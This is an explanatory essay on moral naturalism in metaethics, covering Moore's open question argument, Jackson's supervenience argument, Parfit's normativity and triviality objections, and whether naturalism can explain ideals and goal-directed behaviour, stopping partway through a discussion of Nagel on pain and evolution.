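# Can moral naturalism explain normative and purposive thought?

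## What it means to call values natural facts

Moral naturalism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are about, whether any are true and how anyone could know. It holds that moral facts exist, do not depend on anyone's attitude to them, and are natural facts, of the same broad kind as those biologists and psychologists study. Aristotelian and Confucian ethics both have naturalistic elements, but moral naturalism became a separate doctrine only in 1903, when the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked it in *Principia Ethica*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), Moore's rejection of the view shaped moral theory for nearly a century. Philosophers began to rebuild it in the 1980s, and it is now one of the most popular views in metaethics, perhaps the most popular.

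Moral facts seem to be normative, meaning that they concern what is good, what one ought to do or what one has reason to do, rather than what is merely the case. A naturalist who says that value is some natural fact must therefore explain both why that fact should bear on what anyone does and how people come to think in terms of ideals and ends. Much of the vocabulary in this dispute is ambiguous, and a stock philosophical example, the claim that goodness is pleasure, helps to keep the meanings apart.

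### Realists and their opponents

Moral realists hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone believes or feels about them. If goodness were pleasure, for example, it would exist only where there were minds to feel it, but nobody's opinion of pleasure would make it good. Realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. A naturalist may say that goodness and pleasure are the same property. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are neither natural nor supernatural, so a non-naturalist can agree that every pleasure is good but still hold that its goodness is a separate property. Supernaturalists identify moral facts with supernatural facts, usually facts about God.

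Anti-realists disagree with all of these views at different points, which Finlay (2007) sorts by a series of questions in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*. Expressivists deny that moral claims are true or false independently of attitudes; they think someone who calls pleasure good is expressing a favourable attitude to it. Error theorists think that "pleasure is good" makes a factual claim, but a false one, because there are no facts of that kind. Subjectivists accept moral facts and say that these consist in what people want, or would want under certain conditions. Finlay's last question is whether morality has authority over people regardless of their desires. Non-naturalists tend to answer yes and naturalists no, though Finlay warns that the match is inexact.

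Most anti-realists, like moral naturalists, believe that only natural things exist, so Suikkanen (2016), in *Naturalism in Metaethics*, counts expressivism as a version of naturalism. Some subjectivists qualify as naturalists too. A person can thus be a naturalist about the world but reject moral naturalism because she thinks a natural world cannot contain moral facts.

### The trouble with "natural"

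Moore gave an early definition in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia*. He took nature to be the subject matter of the natural sciences and psychology, and so to include everything that exists in time. He found natural properties harder to define because he thought that some natural objects are good but that goodness is not a natural property. His test for a natural property was whether one can imagine it existing in time by itself. C. D. Broad objected that it is hard to see how even the brownness of a penny could do that, and Moore eventually dropped the test.

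No definition of "natural" is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight ways to distinguish natural properties from non-natural ones. Suikkanen reduces them to three main ones: natural properties are those that people can observe with the senses, those that have causes or effects, or those that scientists use in their best explanations. Each has a weakness. If natural facts are whatever scientists study, then what is natural depends on what scientists happen to have studied. If natural facts are those with causal effects, a god who intervened in the world would count as natural.

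The usual, workable compromise is to define a natural fact as one that broadly scientific methods can discover. Even so, the label can be surprising. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that natural facts wholly constitute the moral facts, which sounds like naturalism, but he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks people know moral truths by intuition and reflection, not by scientific methods. Pleasure raises few of these worries. It has causes and effects, and psychologists study it, so if goodness is pleasure, goodness is natural.

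### Three things "reduce" can mean

Someone who says that goodness reduces to pleasure may be claiming that the word "good" means "pleasant", as "vixen" means "female fox". Philosophers call this view analytic naturalism. If the claim is true, anyone could in principle establish it by reflecting on what the words mean.

She may instead be claiming that "good" and "pleasant" pick out the same property, even though the words differ in meaning. The model is the identity of water and H2O. People used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and only through inquiry did they learn that water is H2O. Philosophers call this kind of identity synthetic.

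Or she may mean that goodness consists in pleasure, as less fundamental things consist in more fundamental ones. Although this sounds like the identity claim, the two conflict, because if goodness is identical with pleasure, neither can be more fundamental than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a related theory, that rightness is the property of conducing to pleasure. On that theory, rightness is identical with the whole complex property but less fundamental than its ingredients, pleasure and conducing. Philosophers have used "reduce" for both relations.

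The label "non-reductive naturalism" often causes confusion. Nicholas Sturgeon, one of a group known as the Cornell realists, wrote that naturalism is plainly reductionist in one sense, because it says that moral facts are nothing but natural facts. But he denied that anyone must be able to replace moral terms with non-moral descriptions, and the Cornell realists call their naturalism "non-reductive" only for that reason. If asked which natural property goodness is, they can answer that it is goodness. A reductive naturalist, by contrast, tries to say in non-moral terms what value or rightness consists in, as hedonists do when they say that value consists in pleasure.

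### Moore's open question

Moore's argument against naturalism starts from proposed definitions. In the form that most philosophers now use, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant".
2. Then the question "granted that this is pleasant, is it good?" should be closed: anyone who understands the words should be able to see the answer, as with "granted that he is a bachelor, is he unmarried?"
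3. But the question is open. A person can understand it perfectly well and still doubt the answer.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. The same goes for any other description of a natural property that one puts in place of "pleasant".
6. So goodness is not identical with any natural property.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Henry Sidgwick had used a form of the argument earlier. The argument works equally well on "right" or "ought".

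The argument has a gap between its last two steps, because steps 1 to 5 concern meanings and step 6 concerns a property. An early chemist could have understood the words perfectly well and still asked "granted that this is H2O, is it water?", but it would have been a mistake to conclude that water is not H2O. When Moore wrote, philosophers generally assumed that a word's meaning fixes what it refers to, so two terms for one property would have to share a meaning. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke undermined that assumption in the 1970s, and naturalists such as Richard Boyd then applied the new theories of reference to moral words. The argument also does not count against non-reductive naturalists, who offer no definition for it to test.

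It is less settled how well the open question argument works against its proper target. W. K. Frankena complained in 1939 that it begs the question, since a convinced hedonist who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will not find the question open. Defenders can fall back on the more modest premise that such questions *seem* open to competent speakers, and argue that the best explanation is that they are open. But they might seem open for other reasons. Competent speakers follow grammatical rules that they would not recognise if someone wrote them down, and the standards behind "good" may be hidden from its users in the same way. Expressivists argue instead that granting that something is pleasant is not yet favouring it, so there is always something left to settle.

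Most philosophers think Moore's argument defeats simple definitions. The comparison with water saves naturalism from refutation, but it isn't evidence that any moral identity is true. Chemists could explain in detail why water is H2O, and a naturalist who claims that goodness is pleasure needs a comparable explanation. Derek Parfit and others have since recast Moore's worry so that it applies to facts as well as words.

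### What naturalism promises

One attraction of moral naturalism is that it lets people gain moral knowledge by ordinary means. If goodness is pleasure, for example, they can learn which things are good by observation, as they learn which kinds of upbringing make children honest. Non-naturalists usually appeal to intuition instead. Many of them also hold that moral properties have no effects, which makes it look like a coincidence that human intuitions, psychological states with natural causes, should match the moral facts. The naturalist's advantage is real but partial, because measuring pleasure does not establish that goodness consists in pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that some mystery may remain about how naturalists could come to know this.

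Naturalism's other large attraction comes from a pattern that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it were exactly like the first in the sum taken, the trust betrayed, the consequences and every other natural respect. Philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the natural, meaning that there can be no moral difference without a natural difference. *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes several strengths of this thesis. On weak supervenience, acts alike in their natural features are alike morally within any one possible world (a complete way things might have been). That would allow one world in which maximising happiness makes acts right and another, with the same natural facts, in which it does not. Strong supervenience rules this out by requiring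 acts with the same natural features to be morally alike across all possible worlds.

The claim that moral facts supervene on natural facts describes a pattern without explaining it. Väyrynen (2016) argues that because the pattern is supposed to hold necessarily, it needs an explanation, and a theory that cannot give a good one is to that extent worse than its rivals. Naturalists can easily explain it, since if moral facts are natural facts, they cannot vary while the natural facts stay the same. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, concludes that non-naturalists have few attractive options. Some of them propose moral laws that connect the two kinds of fact. More boldly, Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen deny that moral principles hold in every possible world and claim that these principles have their own, weaker kind of necessity. Sturgeon, though a naturalist,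 saw no reason why anyone who is not a naturalist should accept supervenience. If he is right, supervenience is a consequence of naturalism and poor evidence for it.

### Jackson's argument from supervenience to identity

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the pattern than that it favours naturalism. He sketched his argument with Philip Pettit before publishing it in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), and he uses "descriptive" where others say "natural". Descriptive terms are those left once we remove "good", "right" and the other ethical words from the language.

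1. Any two possible worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically.
2. Take any ethical sentence, such as "something good happened", and collect all the possible worlds in which it is true.
3. For each of these worlds there is, in principle, an enormously long sentence that gives its full descriptive nature. Call these sentences D1, D2 and so on.
4. Join them with "or" to make a single sentence, D. It contains only descriptive terms.
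5. Wherever the ethical sentence is true, one of D1, D2 and the rest is true, so D is true.
6. Wherever D is true, the world matches one of the collected worlds descriptively. By step 1 it matches that world ethically too, so the ethical sentence is true.
7. The same method works for single predicates. For "good" there is some descriptive predicate N, probably endless, such that necessarily a thing is good if and only if it is N.
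8. Properties that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are the same property.
9. So goodness is N, a descriptive property.

The best-known objection is to Step 8. Every triangular figure must also be trilateral. Yet being triangular seems to be a matter of having three angles and being trilateral a matter of having three sides, which makes them two properties that always go together. Goodness and N might likewise be two properties that necessarily go together. Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, answer the parallel case of equilateral and equiangular triangles. They hold that such examples distinguish two concepts, not two ways that things might be. They also say that the step from equivalence to identity is "not a proof", only a very strong case. The strength of that case depends on what a property is, which metaphysicians have not settled.

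Critics have also challenged other steps. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, grants that the endless predicate exists but denies that it picks out a natural property, since joining unlike things with "or" need not yield a real kind. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, disputes step 7. The supervenience that Jackson cites compares whole worlds, but the result about predicates follows only from stronger claims, which Williamson finds more doubtful.

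Even if all these objections fail, the argument shows only that goodness is some descriptive property. Hedonists and their rivals can each still claim that it is the property they favor. A list of every possible good situation also does nothing to explain why those situations matter to anyone.

### Facts, judgments and the capacity to judge

If pleasure is good, then it is a normative fact that pleasure is good. A woman's belief that pleasure is good is a fact about her mind, and it would remain one even if she were wrong. Her capacity to think of anything as good is a third matter. It differs from enjoying or wanting something, and a creature with feelings and wants might lack it.

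An explanation of one of these can leave the others untouched. Identifying goodness with pleasure would explain what goodness is, but not why anyone judges that pleasure is good, since an animal could feel a great deal of pleasure without having any such thought. Expressivists explain what it is to judge something good by appeal to desire-like attitudes, which psychologists already recognise, and they need no independent facts about value to do it. Supervenience can likewise be a claim about acts or about judges. The claim about acts is that two identical acts cannot differ in rightness. The claim about judges is that anyone who judges differently of two acts she believes to be identical is making a mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a philosopher could accept this second claim without believing in ethical properties at all.

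The capacity is the easiest of the three to overlook, because explanations of judgments usually presuppose it. A psychologist may correctly trace someone's belief that lying is wrong to a strict upbringing, but this explanation presupposes that the child could come to think of an act as wrong and did not merely learn to fear the punishment.

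## The objection that natural facts cannot be normative

Naturalists answered Moore by pointing out that two terms with different meanings can refer to the same property. Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, agreed that "water" and "H2O" do so but denied that a normative term and a natural one ever could. He made his case in *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes appeared in 2011. If normative truths turned out to be reducible, he wrote, he and the earlier moral philosophers Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross "would have wasted much of our lives".

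Parfit could accept that natural facts can settle what some set of rules requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* gives the example of chess, where there is a reason to castle early. That reason seems to have no real claim on anyone who doesn't care about the game, and nobody finds it mysterious. Parfit's objection was about a fact's *counting in favour* of doing or wanting something, in a sense that he thought no one could helpfully define in other words. In *Reasons and motivation* (1997), he compared normative concepts to those of time and logic, which we do not expect to explain in non-temporal or non-logical terms.

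### Parfit's normativity objection

In one of Parfit's recurring examples, a guest in a burning hotel can save her life only by jumping, and she thinks that she ought to jump. A naturalist might say that the normative fact that she ought to jump is the same as the fact that jumping would best fulfil the desires she would have if she were fully informed. Parfit objects to treating these as the same fact.

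1. The fact that jumping would best fulfil her informed desires is a psychological fact, and so a natural one.
2. The fact that she ought to jump is normative.
3. Anyone who understands "ought" can see that these could not be the same fact, just as anyone who understands the words can see that rivers could not be sonnets and that heat could not be a shade of blue.
4. If our concepts rule out an identity in this way, no discovery could show it to be true.
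5. The same goes for any other natural fact that one puts in place of the fact about her desires.
6. So no normative fact is a natural fact.

Moore argued that understanding "good" leaves open whether pleasure is good. Parfit's third step is a stronger claim, that understanding "ought" is enough to rule out the naturalist's view. He can still accept that scientists discovered what heat is. The ordinary concept of heat is the concept of whichever property melts solids and causes certain sensations, so it allows that property to be molecular energy, though it rules out a shade of blue.

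A naturalist must deny the third step, and can ask why a concept that fails to establish an identity should exclude it. Chappell (2011), in *The Normativity Objection to Metaethical Naturalism*, answers that anyone with the slightest grasp of reasons knows that to be a reason is not to be a cabbage. But a concept can rule out some candidates without ruling out all of them. People who knew no chemistry could still tell that water was not a prime number. To exclude every natural property, Chappell also argues that normative facts are not natural, because their full nature can be grasped only with normative concepts, while natural facts can be fully grasped without them.

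David Copp, a naturalist, can explain what is right in the first of these premises. Suppose that wrongness is the property of undermining the general welfare. Someone who lacked the concept of wrongness could know that torture undermines the general welfare, but she could not believe that torture is wrong or make it her policy to avoid wrongdoing. Copp calls these losses significant, in a passage Parfit quotes in *Responses* (2017). But on Copp's view, she is missing only another way of thinking about the same property. If "fully grasp" means knowing what a property is, the naturalist can deny that this requires normative concepts. If it means being able to think of the property in every way that people do, then natural concepts do not give a full grasp of natural facts either, and Chappell's other premise fails.

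According to *What Normativity Cannot Be*, Parfit's objection can be improved, but perhaps only by adding that normative concepts are *transparent*, meaning that they reveal the nature of the properties they ascribe. "Water" is not transparent, since someone can understand the word without knowing that water is H2O. If "ought" were transparent, anyone who understood it would know what kind of property it ascribes and could compare that property with any natural one. This would give the third step real support. But the transparency claim is highly controversial, and naturalists who model "ought" on "water" already reject it.

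That model has its own problem. Howard and Laskowski (2019), in *The World is Not Enough*, read Parfit's objection as a dilemma for naturalists who follow Kripke's theory of reference. These naturalists say that a person can understand "good" without knowing what goodness is, so they need to explain how she can tell, without investigation, that goodness is not a cabbage.

### The triviality objection

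Parfit's other main argument concerns what a naturalist could learn from her own theory. His example is the utilitarian belief that

(A) when an act would maximise happiness, it is what we ought to do.

Sidgwick, a non-naturalist, would say that maximising happiness gives an act the *different* property of being what we ought to do. A utilitarian naturalist says instead that

(C) maximising happiness is the same property as being what we ought to do.

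Parfit calls a claim like (A) *substantive* if people might disagree with it or learn something from it. He calls it *positive* if it implies that things with a certain natural property also have some different, normative property. He then argues:

1. (A) makes a substantive claim about what we ought to do, and the fact that it states, if it is true, might be positive as well as substantive.
2. If (C) were true, (A) could state no fact of that kind. There would be no different property for it to ascribe, and (A) would be only another way of stating that acts that would maximise happiness would maximise happiness.
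3. So (C) is not true.

J. L. Dowell and David Sobel took Parfit to mean that naturalists cannot even state an informative identity. Parfit replied that (C), if true, would be far from trivial, but that we would learn something negative from it, namely that no further property of being what we ought to do exists, and that this could not help anyone to decide well. He aimed the objection at those he called Soft Naturalists, who think that all facts are natural but that we still need normative claims to guide us. It does not apply to Hard Naturalists, who think that we could drop such claims and state all the facts in other terms.

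Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, finds the argument invalid. The first premise requires only that (A) imply *some* different normative property, which need not be the property of being what we ought to do. So (A) could be positive even if (C) were true, provided that "ought" has some further normative implication. If Parfit insisted that the different property must be the one that (C) mentions, the first premise would presuppose that (C) is false, and no one who accepts (C) would have a reason to grant that premise.

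Parfit answers that the argument is plainly valid: if (A) might state such a fact, and could not do so if (C) were true, then (C) is not true. Schroeder replies with a parallel case in which Parfit spent last week in either Hawaii or Alaska, and we don't know which. If he was in Alaska, he could not have been in Hawaii. For all we know, he might have been in Hawaii. It does not follow that he wasn't in Alaska, only that he might not have been. By the same reasoning, Parfit's premises show at most that (C) might be false, which everyone already knew.

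Parfit also raised what he called the Lost Property Problem. If (A) ascribes some further normative property, the naturalist must find that property and reduce it too, and the objection will arise again. Schroeder, who reduces reasons to facts about desires, answers that mentioning a reason normally suggests that it is fairly weighty, and that weight is normative. He explains weight in terms of reasons and reduces only reasons directly to the non-normative, so there is no regress. This works for Schroeder, but a utilitarian who accepts (C) cannot simply use the same answer and would have to find some further implication of "ought". The charge that the first premise begs the question is more useful to naturalists in general, because it doesn't depend on any particular reduction.

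Schroeder also argues that Parfit did not waste his life, even if naturalism is true. He says that Parfit greatly advanced ethics by writing *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and that advancing ethics is among the things that matter most. Schroeder is more confident of these claims than of any reduction, and he would give up a reduction that conflicted with them. Parfit thinks every reduction conflicts with them, because nothing would matter if mattering were a natural property. Schroeder's caution does not refute this, but it means Parfit must argue for the conflict and cannot rely on how bad it would be if naturalism were true.

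### "Just too different"

Other non-naturalists put less weight on formal argument. David Enoch wrote in 2011 that normative facts are "just too different from natural ones to be a subset thereof". Laskowski (2020), in *Resisting Reductive Realism*, takes this line as typical of how many philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, react to reduction. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon treats facts about reasons as the basic normative facts, so for him the gap is between an ordinary fact and the fact that it is a reason for someone to act. McNaughton and Rawling, who hold a similar view, give the example in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons* of a woman who would enjoy walking on the fells. It is a plain fact about her psychology that she would enjoy it, and only the further fact that her enjoyment gives her a reason to go is normative. Non-naturalists can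 therefore agree that reasons themselves are natural facts.

Michael Huemer turned the reaction into a short argument in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He argues that value properties are radically different from natural properties, and that radically different things do not reduce to one another, so value properties do not reduce to natural ones. He compares such a reduction to the proposal that the planet Neptune is Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. Which premise a naturalist should deny depends on what "radically different" means. If it means that the properties *seem* very unlike each other, the second premise is false, since heat does not seem much like the motion of molecules but reduces to it. If it means that the properties differ in nature, the naturalist will deny the first premise, which Huemer supports only by appealing to the impression that they differ.

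Schroeder thinks that philosophers find reduction incredible partly because they argue about it too abstractly. He says the only way to find out whether a reduction works is to propose one in detail and test it against what we already know about reasons and obligations. On this approach, anyone who wants to dismiss all reductions at once must name a truth about the normative that every one of them would get wrong. Enoch suggests that the denial of reduction may itself be one of the truths a theory has to respect. This meets the demand, but only for people who already find it obvious that no reduction could succeed and who trust that impression.

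Laskowski finds reductive theories hard to believe although he is sympathetic to them, and he reports that Copp has the same trouble. He compares the claim that for an action to be good is for it to maximise pleasure with the claim that for a liquid to be alcohol is for it to be a certain compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Many people who calmly accept the claim about alcohol will feel that the claim about goodness could not possibly be true. Laskowski asks what produces this feeling and whether it would arise even if the reduction were true.

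Laskowski prefers to explain why a reduction seems incredible by saying that no one can fully analyse normative concepts. However long a person reflects on "good", she will find no link to "maximises pleasure", even if goodness is just the maximising of pleasure. He also considers an explanation based on Stephen Finlay's theory that "good" always means good for some end, supplied by the context. A reduction might then seem incredible because its proponents look for one thing common to all these uses. But Laskowski thinks it still seems incredible when someone makes the reference to ends explicit.

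If no such links exist, it should be easy to imagine a world with exactly our history in which slavery was not wrong, but most people find this very hard. Laskowski explains this by proposing that using the concept "wrong" partly consists in using some unanalysable natural concept, so someone who imagines all the natural facts about slavery is already thinking of its wrongness. In his full account, using a normative concept also involves non-cognitive states, which resemble desires more than beliefs.

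The details are speculative, and as Laskowski says, there are no experimental data yet on why philosophers resist reduction. But his main point doesn't depend on the details. An impression is good evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to have it if the claim were false. If normative and natural concepts are as disconnected as Laskowski suggests, people would find reductions incredible whether or not one of them was true. This doesn't support any reduction, but it does mean that non-naturalists need a reason to trust the impression. Transparency would supply one if they could establish it.

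### Is goodness like heat?

The naturalist's defence has so far relied largely on a comparison with scientific discoveries, which Parfit rejected in his reply to Julia Markovits. Markovits proposes that for a fact to count in favour of an act is for it to show how the act would fulfil some desire that the person has, or would have after informed deliberation. She compares this with the discovery that heat is molecular energy.

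Parfit says that to be hot, in the relevant sense, is to have the property that has certain effects, such as melting solids. Scientists discovered that molecular energy is the property *that has* these effects, which is different from the property *of having* them. Similarly, the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine. On this account, the discovery about heat was informative because it related molecular energy to something else, namely those effects.

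The same reasoning applies to (C). A utilitarian could say that maximising happiness is the property that *makes* an act what we ought to do. This would be informative, but the further property, being what we ought to do, is normative, and the claim doesn't reduce it. Sidgwick could accept this claim. If she says instead that maximising happiness *is* the property of being what we ought to do, she has no further property to relate it to, and Parfit thinks she is left with the triviality that acts that maximise happiness maximise happiness.

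McNaughton and Rawling reach a similar conclusion more quickly. They argue that if one property holds *because* of another, the two cannot be the same. If Anne has a reason to read to Betty because it would please them both, then being something Anne has a reason to do cannot be the same property as being something that would please them both. But Parfit's own discussion of heat counts against this principle. He allows that the movement of an object's molecules makes it hot, even though "makes" here implies "is the same as". So "makes" and "because" do not always relate two different properties. A naturalist who thinks that they do in ethics could give up the claim of strict identity and say instead that being what we ought to do *consists in* maximising happiness.

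Copp offers a different account of how an identity claim can be informative. On what he calls the worldly conception, facts are states of affairs, and "water is water" and "water is H2O" state the same fact. On a finer, propositional conception, facts are true propositions, and the two sentences state different facts. Someone who learns that water is H2O therefore learns something new, even though there is no additional worldly fact. Similarly, if wrongness is the property of undermining the general welfare, a person who already knows that an act would undermine it can still learn that the act is wrong, by applying a further concept to the same property.

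Copp accepts that normative facts, in the propositional sense, are not natural facts. Parfit welcomed this and concluded that Copp believes in non-natural normative facts, so their main disagreement was over. That conclusion seems hasty, because Copp still holds that there is no additional worldly fact of wrongness, which is what most naturalists have wanted to say from the beginning.

A naturalist can also accept Parfit's account of heat and look for a further property that is not normative. Perhaps "ought" refers to whatever property plays a certain role in how people deliberate and decide what to do. It would then be a discovery that maximising happiness plays that role. Parfit anticipated this kind of answer and replied that a claim about a further, non-normative property could not give us positive normative information. Dowell and Sobel respond that the naturalist takes (C) itself to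 be normative, not the claim about the further property.

The argument now depends on what Parfit counts as normative information. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that Parfit treats triviality as metaphysical rather than conceptual, so a moral claim is substantive only if it ascribes an irreducibly normative property. Naturalists have no reason to accept that test, since it assumes that they are wrong. The replies therefore meet the charge that identifying a moral property with a natural one could tell us nothing, but they leave the comparison with heat incomplete. Scientists could list the effects that the word "heat" had led them to look for and show that molecular energy produces them. A naturalist needs an equally definite description of what "good" or "ought" leads us to look for, and must explain why whatever fits it should count in favour of doing anything.

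### What Railton and Parfit conceded

The moral naturalist Peter Railton took up this problem in an essay for *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), Peter Singer's edited collection of responses to Parfit. Parfit replied in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), which has separate chapters on Railton's defence of Soft Naturalism and on what Parfit calls Railton's resolution of their disagreements.

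Railton thinks of concepts as having job descriptions, which set out what a property must be like to fit the concept. Finding out which property fits can take a great deal of work, and a single property may fit two quite different descriptions. We could therefore need both normative and natural concepts, because their job descriptions differ, even if every property that fits them is natural.

Parfit saw a resemblance between Railton's use of job descriptions and a distinction of his own. *Being the only even prime number* and *being the positive square root of 4* necessarily apply only to the number 2. Like being triangular and being trilateral, they are one property in a coarse sense and two in a finer one. Parfit called properties in the finer sense "description-fitting" and thought we can speak of them without adding anything to what exists. Railton agreed that he uses job descriptions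 in much the same way, and that properties in this sense help people draw distinctions and convey important information. According to the volume's summary on Schweitzer Online, Railton has "widened his view" by accepting some further claims and has suggested that his view could be combined with Parfit's.

Parfit conceded that in 2011 he had misunderstood Railton. He also made much clearer that his non-natural properties were only of the description-fitting kind. On the theory he now called Non-Realist Cognitivism, some normative claims are true, but not because they correspond to anything in reality. He thought they resemble the truths of arithmetic, which would not become doubtful if there turned out to be no such objects as numbers.

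Parfit concluded that he and Railton had resolved their main disagreements, but he did not think he had done so with every naturalist. In *Responses*, published the same year, he repeated the triviality objection against Soft Naturalism and wrote that the views of naturalists who accept no non-natural normative facts can come close to nihilism. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he also argued that the remaining disagreements should be settled in favour of his own theory.

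In a 2018 review of both books, Laskowski was not persuaded that Railton and Parfit agreed. Both use description-fitting properties to help explain what people mean and what they can learn from one another. Railton already believed that normative concepts were distinctive in these ways, so he could call the difference one of "properties" without changing his mind about what the world contains. Parfit seems to have given up more, because if non-natural properties add nothing to reality, a naturalist can accept them and still hold that reality is entirely natural. Parfit's remaining claim is that normative truths need nothing in reality to make them true, which he supports by comparing them with arithmetic. But Laskowski points out that philosophers of mathematics are just as divided over what makes arithmetic true.

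## The demand to explain ideals and reasoning toward ends

Suppose that naturalists can meet all of Parfit's objections and that goodness is some natural property N, such as pleasure or something more complicated. People do more than seek and enjoy N. They also form ideals, criticise their own desires and act for the sake of ends. The claim that goodness is N does not explain how creatures made of natural parts can do any of these things.

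### Trying to become more honest

Clara tells small lies. She exaggerates her part in other people's projects and invents excuses when she is late. The lies work, and on most days she doesn't want to stop, but she thinks she is less honest than she ought to be. She decides to correct her next false excuse as soon as she makes it, and she asks a friend to challenge her stories. When she lets a lie stand, she counts it as a failure, not a change of mind.

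Clara may never live up to her ideal, so it is not a prediction. She also uses it to criticise what she wants, so it does not simply describe what she wants. Perhaps she has a further desire, to be someone who wants to lie less. But she might also want to be a smoother liar, and if she asks which of these two desires she should act on, finding out which is stronger doesn't seem to answer her question.

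Velleman (2002) offers an account of how ideals like hers motivate people. According to Riggle's *Personal Ideals as Metaphors*, Velleman holds that someone who acts on an ideal adopts a kind of fictional picture of herself. Clara would correct her excuse by thinking of herself as an honest woman, which she isn't yet. Velleman thinks that emulating an ideal is often rational but can lead people to act irrationally. A reply, *Motivation by Ideal. A reaction to J.David Velleman* (2004), recommends identifying with the quest for an ideal rather than with the ideal itself, on the ground that moral ideals go beyond any attempt to formulate or realise them.

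If Velleman is right, we know something about how an ideal could move Clara. But a man who models himself on a ruthless swindler could be moved in the same way. We can't learn from an account of motivation what would make Clara's ideal better than his, or whether anything does.

### The argument

The argument that naturalists have left something out here has no standard version. The one below combines claims from several philosophers, none of whom makes the whole argument.

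1. People have ideals, and their ideals affect what they take themselves to have reason to do.
2. When someone corrects an impulse by moral reasoning, she takes herself to be responding to reasons that justify her conclusion. She does not think that these reasons get their authority from biology or culture.
3. To explain what she does as an action, we must know what she saw as good in it. It is not enough to list causes.
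4. Behaviour has a goal only if it is of real value to something.
5. Some judgments about what is good are true, and it is not a lucky accident that people can make them.
6. So a full account of value must explain how people can think of things as good and how they can be right.
7. The claim that goodness is N explains neither.
8. So a naturalist who offers only that claim has not given a full account of value.

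Sarah Buss accepts step 1. She says her commitments to being kind, brave and a good enough friend play an important role in what she takes herself to have reason to do. Steps 2 and 5 come from Thomas Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). Talbot Brewer defends step 3 in work that Lott's *Explaining Value* (2014) discusses alongside Nagel's. Step 4 comes from Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992). Everyone should be able to accept step 7, since even a true identity leaves people's judgments about goodness unexplained.

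The conclusion is modest, because a theory can be incomplete without being false. To show that no naturalist could complete the theory, a critic must find something in steps 2 to 5 that natural facts could not explain.

### Do goals require value?

Step 4 applies even to things that cannot think. A woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal, but a pendulum coming to rest does not. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and its followers hoped to explain this difference without mentioning value. On their account, a system has a goal if it tends to reach some state from many starting points and to return there after disturbances. In mammals, for example, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, at rates that keep the blood at about 90% water.

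Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl passes the same test. It rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back when nudged, but it isn't trying to get anywhere. Requiring a more complicated system doesn't fix the test. If we require two independent forces that restore the system to its state, a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet qualifies. If we require a long and indirect chain of causes, we can hang one pendulum from another on a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and the system still has no goal.

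He suggests that the marble lacks value. A creature might have an organ of balance consisting of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The organ would have a function and contribute to the creature's goal of staying upright. The marble would roll exactly as it did before, but its rolling would now benefit something. He means a real benefit, which doesn't depend on what any third party values. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant has no attitude to water.

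This helps the critic of naturalism less than it may seem to. Bedau says his proposal fits many theories of value, and he thinks it fairly uncontroversial that we can find out empirically whether a plant is flourishing. A naturalist can therefore accept step 4 and add that the value in question is natural.

Accepting it does limit which naturalist theories she can hold. Plants presumably feel nothing, so a hedonist who identifies all goodness with pleasure must either deny that a root grows toward water for the plant's benefit or admit a second kind of goodness. If a naturalist instead explains goodness in terms of ends, her explanation will be circular if ends in turn require goodness. Bedau replies that such a circle might still be informative, because the two notions could belong to a single theory. That seems right, but the theory would not reduce value to anything non-evaluative. Karen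 Neander avoids the circle by defining a trait's function as the effect for which it was selected. *Teleological Explanation* discusses this view.

Real benefit is also a poor test for human action. A man may take pills for the sake of his health even though they do nobody any good. Bedau grants that his proposal needs qualification. Step 3 is more plausible in the pill example, because the man sees something good in taking them whether or not he is right. As Lott reports, Brewer thinks that mentioning a desire helps to explain an action only if it shows why the action seemed worth choosing. Otherwise, the desire might be a mere obsession.

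But things can seem good without being good. Clara's lies seem worth telling because they spare her embarrassment, and we can understand why she tells them without supposing there are facts about value. So, given step 3, a naturalist must explain how things can seem good to people, but so must expressivists and error theorists. Brewer also claims, more strongly, that we cannot make full sense of friendship and of our lives without taking ourselves to be dimly aware of objective goods, which a subjectivist will deny.

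### Nagel on pain and evolution

Nagel is sure that pain is really bad, not just something that people hate. But a Darwinian can explain the aversion to pain without mentioning its badness. Animals that avoided pain also avoided injury, so they were more likely to survive and reproduce. Even if pain were good in itself, natural selection would still have made us averse to it, and we would never have noticed the mistake. Vision is different because animals that see what is in front of them do better than animals that don't, so we have reason to expect eyesight to be fairly accurate.

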